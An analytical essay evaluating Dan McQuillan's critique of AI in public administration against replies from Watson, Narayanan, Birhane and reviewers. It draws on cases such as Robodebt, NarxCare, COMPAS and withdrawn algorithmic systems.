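In *The Political Affinities of AI* (2019), McQuillan objects that people treat transparency as sufficient, as if AI were entering "well-functioning and genuinely democratic polities". Stamboliev (2023), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, makes a similar point about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Many scholars responded to it by calling for more explainable AI so that decision-makers could intervene, but Stamboliev thinks we should worry less about transparency and more about giving citizens power.

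Agencies also have a financial reason to offer explanations without appeals. Narayanan notes that appeals require human staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Software can print an explanation on every letter at almost no cost.

Explanation still has some value. If Australia's Robodebt letters had explained the income averaging, more people could have seen that their debts were false. A Dutch court struck down SyRI partly because it could not check how the model worked.

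### The pragmatist reply

Watson and colleagues give the fullest reply to McQuillan's kind of argument. They contrast "dogmatism", the expectation that technology will solve social problems, with "scepticism", an emphasis on its harms. Strong sceptics, in their account, also doubt that we can establish objective facts or find shared values by which to judge them. In describing this strong version, Watson and colleagues cite the neoplatonism article for the view that data science puts mathematical order above lived experience.

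They concede that mathematics cannot settle what is fair, and warn that fairness toolkits from companies such as Microsoft and Google encourage users to leave the thinking to a trusted brand. They also accept that audit firms may be lenient with their clients.

But Watson and colleagues think it is a mistake to refuse to quantify. Somebody still has to decide who gets a loan or a job, and the usual alternative is expert judgement, which is open to bias, caprice and fraud even with some procedural safeguards. They argue that if historical data are full of human prejudice, as sceptics say, opposing the technology hands decisions back to the institutions that produced it. In their view, a model should therefore be compared with the existing bureaucracy. They cite research on American housing vouchers and school funding, where officials sort people into broad categories and so treat quite different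 levels of need the same.

They add that institutions still make the trade-off when they avoid putting numbers on it. A court that never says how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent one crime still makes that choice through the number of people it detains. They want institutions to set out such choices case by case and let the people affected influence them.

McQuillan has two good answers. First, he isn't a strong sceptic in their sense. In the same article he says that critics of science do not claim it "just makes things up", and he wants to strengthen empirical methods by including more perspectives. Second, the institution never gave up the decision. It chose the software, the data and the cut-off, and its staff decide how to use the score. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties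 relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas, according to a study that Narayanan cites. Within any one county, both groups saw similar increases in release. A fairness test of the scores alone would have missed this difference in how judges used them.

Watson and colleagues are right about the comparison, though. To show that AI makes an institution worse, McQuillan needs evidence of what the institution did, or would have done, without it. Some of the evidence goes against him. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm could have cut jailing by up to 42 per cent with no rise in crime, while reducing racial disparities. Kentucky's experience is a reason to think real judges may not produce such gains, but a critic still has to address the simulation's results.

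Watson and colleagues also confuse SyRI with the childcare benefits scandal. The scandal would have supported their argument better, because much of the harm came from a rule written by people, which could require parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error.

Watson and colleagues are less convincing on explainability. They compare explanations to maps, which are useful although they leave things out, and argue that the right explanation depends on who is asking. A doctor may need more detail than a patient. They also describe a model of Arctic sea ice whose explanations revealed a feedback loop that climate scientists had overlooked. But scientists want to learn from their model, and doctors and patients usually want the same outcome. A benefits agency often wants a different outcome from the claimant, and the agency writes the explanation. Watson and colleagues treat misunderstanding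 as the main risk of explainability, whereas McQuillan is concerned with due process.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only models simple enough for people to understand directly. Such models would address much of McQuillan's complaint about opacity, but not his objection to ranking.

### Narayanan's criticism from within

Narayanan thinks a decade of work on algorithmic fairness has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. He credits the movement with a few successes, such as changes to a British police tool that flagged too many people from poorer areas, but says that even these took public scrutiny or legal pressure.

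Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the products can predict job performance. Journalists found that one video interview tool scored a candidate much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scores people on their bookshelves could pass a bias audit if black and white candidates owned bookshelves at the same rate. Narayanan calls fairness work in such cases a "bandage for a bandage", because the software distracts from a broken hiring process.

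This is good evidence for McQuillan's claim about legitimation, since the audits helped to sell products whose usefulness nobody had shown. Narayanan says that many scholars also assert or imply a further claim, that small improvements prevent deeper reform, but that this is hard to test.

He proposes that researchers study how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", including their staffing and appeals. McQuillan could answer that this assumes the bureaucracy should exist. A review of *Resisting AI* quotes him as saying that existing systems are "not simply tools that can be turned to good ends or bad", because they have a momentum of their own. On that view, a better appeals process might make it easier to extend a system that should not exist.

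Narayanan accepts that whether to build a system at all is a vital question, but he thinks critics who ask it have given too little attention to technical detail. Numbers can help answer it. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even a short time in jail so bad that detention could be justified only for people at extremely high risk of committing a serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify such people. McQuillan might dislike quantifying the value of liberty, but their conclusion gives him a stronger case against using COMPAS to detain people than the gap in false positive rates does.

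## Structural harm and McQuillan's alternatives to AI ethics

McQuillan's structural claim is that AI would do harm even if engineers corrected every fault in the model. He makes the case for it in pieces, over several works. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Optimisation turns a social problem into a ranking of individuals.
2. Conditions that everyone in the data shares drop out, because they predict nothing.
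3. Agencies short of money use the ranking to ration help.
4. People on the wrong side of the cut-off lose protections without a hearing, which puts them in a partial state of exception.
5. Staff stop reflecting on what they are doing to those people.

The claims about ranking and shared conditions are mostly arithmetic. Some evidence supports the claim about rationing. The claims about states of exception and about staff rely heavily on analogy.

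### Ranking families or lowering the risk

In his clearest example, from the 2021 chapter, McQuillan asks why agencies pay for deep learning models that try to predict which parents will abuse their children. Poverty and drug abuse correlate highly with child abuse, so he would spend the money on poverty reduction and drug treatment instead.

Suppose a district has 1,000 families and expects 60 cases of abuse in a year. A model picks out the 50 families at highest risk, whose risk averages 20 per cent, so they account for about ten of the cases. If intensive help prevents half of those, the model has helped to prevent five. If the district instead raises incomes, and this cuts every family's risk by a tenth, that prevents six cases. But the ranking of families would stay the same, so an agency that only looked at the ranking wouldn't notice the improvement.

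Raising 1,000 incomes probably costs far more than helping 50 families, so the choice depends on evidence about costs and effects. McQuillan offers only a correlation, though he distrusts correlations when they come from a model. There is better evidence from a 2017 study, in which Kerri Raissian and Lindsey Bullinger compared American states and found that a one-dollar rise in the minimum wage was associated with nearly 10 per cent fewer reports of child neglect.

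None of this shows that ranking families hinders efforts to reduce poverty. A social work department could rank families while the finance ministry raised benefits. McQuillan needs the further claim that governments use ranking as a substitute for reducing poverty.

### Rationing

Governments often automate to save money. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes policymakers under financial pressure who turn to technology to cut costs.

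Austria's employment service designed a system that fits McQuillan's account closely. Its model sorted jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, and the service planned to concentrate expensive training on the middle group. The formula lowered a woman's score for being a woman, and lowered it again if she had caring duties. Employers' treatment of mothers thus became a characteristic of each mother, and a reason to spend less on some of them. (The data protection authority blocked the planned national launch in 2020.)

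McQuillan's British evidence is weaker. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* cites a 2017 government strategy that promised automation aided by AI, and an estimate of 120,000 excess deaths linked to the first years of austerity, a figure other researchers dispute. The strategy shows what ministers hoped for, and the deaths, if the estimate is right, resulted from spending cuts rather than software.

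He also discusses the first wave of Covid-19, when British guidelines classed people with autism or learning disabilities as "frail" and so gave them low priority for ventilators. Some local doctors sent disabled people blanket do-not-resuscitate notices. McQuillan calls this triage "figurative" of what algorithms will do. But people wrote those guidelines and notices without machine learning, so the episode shows that institutions can treat disabled people as disposable, not that AI makes them more likely to. Showing that would require the comparison with existing bureaucracy that Watson and colleagues ask for.

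### Partial states of exception

The jurist Carl Schmitt, a Nazi Party member, gave the state of exception its modern form in the 1920s. In Schmitt's theory, the sovereign suspends the law in the name of the public good. McQuillan thinks AI can do something similar on a small scale without anyone declaring an emergency.

McQuillan treats the American no-fly list as the prototype. According to a leaked government guide, putting someone on such a list did not require "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts". But the law still applied, though slowly. In 2014 a federal court ruled that the procedure for challenging a listing violated due process, and the government then began telling American citizens whether they were on the list.

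NarxCare, a database that American doctors and pharmacies use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids, is a better example. Many states require them to consult such databases. Vets often prescribe opioids to dogs in the owner's name, and the system has counted these prescriptions as the owner's. Hospitals and doctors have then refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. McQuillan adds that such systems have used past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction, so a victim may be denied pain relief because of the abuse.

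His other example, Airbnb's "trait analyzer", is based partly on a patent that lists traits such as "badness" and "Machiavellianism". A patent describes what a company might build, so it is weak evidence of what the company does to customers.

The NarxCare refusals are a serious harm, and people had trouble contesting them. But calling them a "partial" state of exception is still an analogy. Agamben's main example is the camp, whose inmates have lost their legal standing. A patient refused by a hospital still has legal standing, but mostly lacks the time, money and information to use it. This suggests a quick appeal and a duty to give reasons as remedies, both of which McQuillan would regard as modest reforms.

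### Thoughtlessness

In *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, McQuillan (2023) applies Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness to hospitals that use AI to help decide which patients to treat first. Arendt wrote about thoughtlessness after watching the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised deportations to the Nazi death camps. She thought he had never really considered what he was doing.

ShotSpotter, a system of street microphones and software that alerts police to possible gunshots, provides some evidence for this. McQuillan says officers responding to its alerts arrive primed to meet someone armed. Chicago's inspector general reported something similar in 2021, finding that frequent alerts in some areas had changed how some officers saw and treated people there.

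Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse, and for a time a technical fault gave them some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had other information about the family and evidently used it. So using a score doesn't have to make staff thoughtless, and managers can probably make thoughtlessness more or less likely through workload and training. In Robodebt, the problem was that the people who objected had no power.

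This gives some force to the question Stürmer and Carrigan ask in their review: "to what extent is this book actually about AI?" They point out that McQuillan calls AI an upgrade to the existing bureaucratic order, and they think he rarely goes beyond twentieth-century criticism of bureaucracy. Their criticism seems right about his arguments on thoughtlessness and states of exception, which would apply equally to a bureaucracy that used paper files. It is less fair to his points about ranking and shared conditions, which follow from how engineers fit models.

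### If AI works well

McQuillan's objections to ranking and rationing apply even if the model makes no mistakes, but other parts of his case depend on AI being fragile. For instance, correct records would have prevented the harm to the owners of sick dogs. He also emphasizes reviews that found no real benefit from any of the hundreds of AI tools built to diagnose or predict Covid-19.

McQuillan has become more dismissive of AI's abilities as AI has improved. In 2023 he called its social benefits "still speculative". The abstract of his March 2026 talk at Western University describes AI as "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims". This is wrong as a general statement. As of late 2026, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

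A narrower version of McQuillan's critique may hold. In a challenge that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used detailed records of several thousand American families to predict outcomes such as eviction. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. Newer models may do better, but they can't recover unrecorded facts or predict bad luck.

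An example in McQuillan's *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* shows the difference between objecting to an AI system's errors and objecting to its purpose. DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led under President Trump, set out to review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. Its staff instructed a language model to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, if they concerned diversity, and to spare those that directly supported patient care. McQuillan objects that a language model "literally understands nothing". A better model would misread fewer contracts, but anyone who objects to the purpose should worry more as models improve, because they would also find the diversity contracts more reliably.

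### What academic AI ethics studies

Andrus, a former Partnership on AI researcher, wanted a mechanism like McQuillan's. Andrus and tang say that people in responsible AI tend to treat bias, opacity and environmental damage as separate problems, and so play "whack-a-mole" with them. They welcome a general theory of harm that goes deeper than blaming capitalism, because it links particular technical features of AI to the politics they appeal to.

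*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) measures how far academic research in the field neglects the social context of AI. It analyses 526 of the 535 papers published at the field's two leading conferences, FAccT and AIES, between 2018 and 2021. Birhane and colleagues read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections. Two people independently coded 91 per cent of the papers and agreed closely. Only 52 per cent of the papers dealt with a concrete application or group of people. Forty per cent never mentioned that AI might affect some groups worse than others, and another 31 per cent mentioned it without much engagement.

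These numbers measure attention to unequal effects, which isn't quite the same as attention to structure. A paper that only compared error rates by race could score well. Birhane and colleagues' closer reading of papers that cite ProPublica's COMPAS study addresses structure more directly. Many of those papers were about making risk scores fairer and didn't discuss why the police arrest some people more than others, or whether better scores would help those people. Birhane and colleagues add that "debiasing" can make a problem seem solved and so discourage work on its causes, which is close to McQuillan's charge.

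But they published this at FAccT, one of the two conferences they criticise. The field was also changing. The share of papers that engaged substantially with unequal effects rose from 12 per cent in 2018 to 37 per cent in 2021, and the share that ignored the subject fell from 61 to 29 per cent. McQuillan's description fits the field in 2018 better than in 2021.

### People's councils

In 2018, McQuillan proposed that people reclaim machine learning by setting up councils wherever automated decisions severely affect them. These would be face-to-face assemblies in which everyone has an equal say. Councils on the same topic, such as borders or social care, would join regionally through deputies they could recall. He took encouragement from Arendt, who saw the councils of the 1956 Hungarian uprising as places where people began something new instead of continuing a process.

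McQuillan offers two more precedents. Psychiatric patients formed patients' councils so that their accounts of their own experience would count alongside those of the professionals. In 1976, shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British weapons manufacturer, drew up a plan to make socially useful products instead. The workforce prototyped ideas for heat pumps, solar cells, wind turbines and hybrid power packs for vehicles. Management rejected the plan, though many of the ideas later became mainstream.

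These are good examples of people making themselves heard by experts and managers, but neither shows a council overruling anybody. McQuillan doesn't say in the 2018 article what would make an agency obey a people's council, and a council that could only advise might end up much like a company's ethics board. He is also vague about who would be a member. Decisions about bail affect both defendants and victims of crime, and a council that included both could well vote for a harsher cut-off than the one in use.

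### Standpoint and care

By 2022 McQuillan had largely stopped talking about reclaiming machine learning. Nathan Schneider, reviewing *Resisting AI*, reads the book as saying that people should resist every incursion of AI into their lives. At the end of the book, McQuillan does allow that AI could be part of social change if it were to "replace optimization with commonization". Schneider notes that McQuillan says little about what such a technology would do.

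The book's alternative ethics draws on feminist standpoint theory and the ethics of care. Standpoint theory holds that people's social position affects what they can know, and that those at the bottom often notice things that those in charge miss. An ethics of care starts from people's dependence on one another and their particular needs, whereas most ethics principles start from general rules. In the NarxCare case, a patient with endometriosis would know why her record listed sedatives prescribed for her dog. A designer who started from her experience would have asked about pets' prescriptions, and perhaps whether a pharmacy should score her at all.

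"Care" is no more precise than "well-being", though, and a company could easily add it to a list of principles. McQuillan avoids this problem by linking care to the councils, where affected people would decide what it requires, but his proposal then depends heavily on the councils.

The reviewers mostly find this part disappointing. Andrus and tang agree that collective action should come before technology, but find the paths forward "vaguer than we had both hoped" and wanted some prototypes of anti-fascist AI. Stürmer and Carrigan call the language "frustratingly metaphysical" and wish McQuillan had asked whether AI could help communities coordinate or share resources fairly. They sum up his advice as "Don't do it", and concede that he may be right. Schneider thinks that assemblies outside established institutions have had a "tragically meager" record in recent years. He sees the American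 screenwriters' strike, which an ordinary trade union won, as the nearest thing to a major victory over corporate AI.

In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan says the idea of the councils "still holds" and suggests forming them from union branches, parent-teacher associations or activist groups. He doesn't name any of these reviewers, but his suggestion partly answers Schneider's objection, because a union branch already has members and can threaten to strike.

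### Why organisations withdraw systems

Organisations abandon AI systems fairly often, without people's councils. Redden and colleagues (Carnegie UK, 2022) counted 61 cancelled public projects in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana (2024) studied 40 cases in which an organisation stopped designing or using a system because of its actual or potential harms. They found that campaigns went through six phases, sometimes more than once: discovery of a harm, diagnosis of its cause, dissemination of the news, dialogue (often an argument) with the system's owner, the owner's decision, and the system's death. Features of the software and the organisation around it helped or hindered the process.

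All 40 campaigns ended in abandonment, so the study can't measure how often such campaigns fail, but it helps show where the remedies McQuillan dismisses might be useful. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 35 per cent for darker-skinned women and under 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. In June 2020 IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least for a time. A fairness metric had revealed the disparity, but the companies acted only two years later, during the mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

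Publicity can work much faster when the people affected can find each other. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used a formula to set A-level grades and lowered nearly 40 per cent of teachers' assessments. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, many protested, and the government gave in four days later. Patients with high NarxCare scores don't all find out on the same day. A people's council might be most useful in cases like theirs, by bringing together people who don't know they have the same problem.

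Two of McQuillan's examples were also withdrawn. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, in 2020, citing its cost. Chicago switched off ShotSpotter in 2024, after electing a mayor who had promised to get rid of it. Budgets and elections are not what McQuillan means by resistance, although activists had campaigned against both systems for years.

### Decomputing

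In June 2024, McQuillan called "decomputing" "a logic for resisting datacentres", according to HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024). He later defined it as a combination of degrowth, the movement against endless economic growth, and a critical politics of technology. It means less computing, above all fewer of the giant data centres behind generative AI, and choosing "convivial" tools, the social critic Ivan Illich's term for tools that leave people free to run their own lives. McQuillan wants councils to ask how any technology affects relations between people, or how it interacts with living things. His model is the GKN car-parts factory in Italy, where workers occupied the site after layoffs and turned to cargo bikes and solar panels. Their approach resembles the Lucas plan, except that they did not wait for management.

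Decomputing gives the councils a definite target. McQuillan tells them to use direct democracy against data centres rather than appeal "fruitlessly" to the authorities. Such appeals have had some success, however. Data Center Watch, a research project, estimated in 2025 that local opposition had blocked $18 billion worth of American data centres and delayed another $46 billion. Much of that opposition went through planning hearings and local courts, and many objectors cared more about noise, water and electricity bills than about AI.

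McQuillan's view of what AI is also changes in his newest writings. In 2018 he saw machine learning as threatening to create injustices of its own. The 2026 preprint treats AI as "diagnostic" of a wider breakdown in the political order, and his talk of the same year calls it a morbid symptom. He asks why governments and investors put so much into something he thinks doesn't work. McQuillan (2025), in *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing*, looks for the answer in the German writer Ernst Jünger's idea of total mobilisation, in which a society throws all its resources into one effort. But if AI works well enough to be worth buying, there is much less to explain. And if AI is mainly a symptom, getting rid of it will leave the wider breakdown in place. McQuillan would reply that AI also makes the breakdown worse, so the argument again depends on the evidence on ranking and rationing.

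The first version of the preprint appeared in March 2026, and McQuillan lists among its funding "BRAID Sustainable AI Futures", from Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council. BRAID is a publicly funded programme on responsible AI. Goldsmiths also lists his 2025 talk, *Responsible AI Means Decomputing*, at a seminar BRAID helped to run. BRAID has therefore supported someone who argues for far less AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that responsible AI work only serves to make AI acceptable. McQuillan could answer that funding him makes the programme look more open-minded. Testing that would require checking whether anyone in BRAID recommends cancelling a system because of his work.
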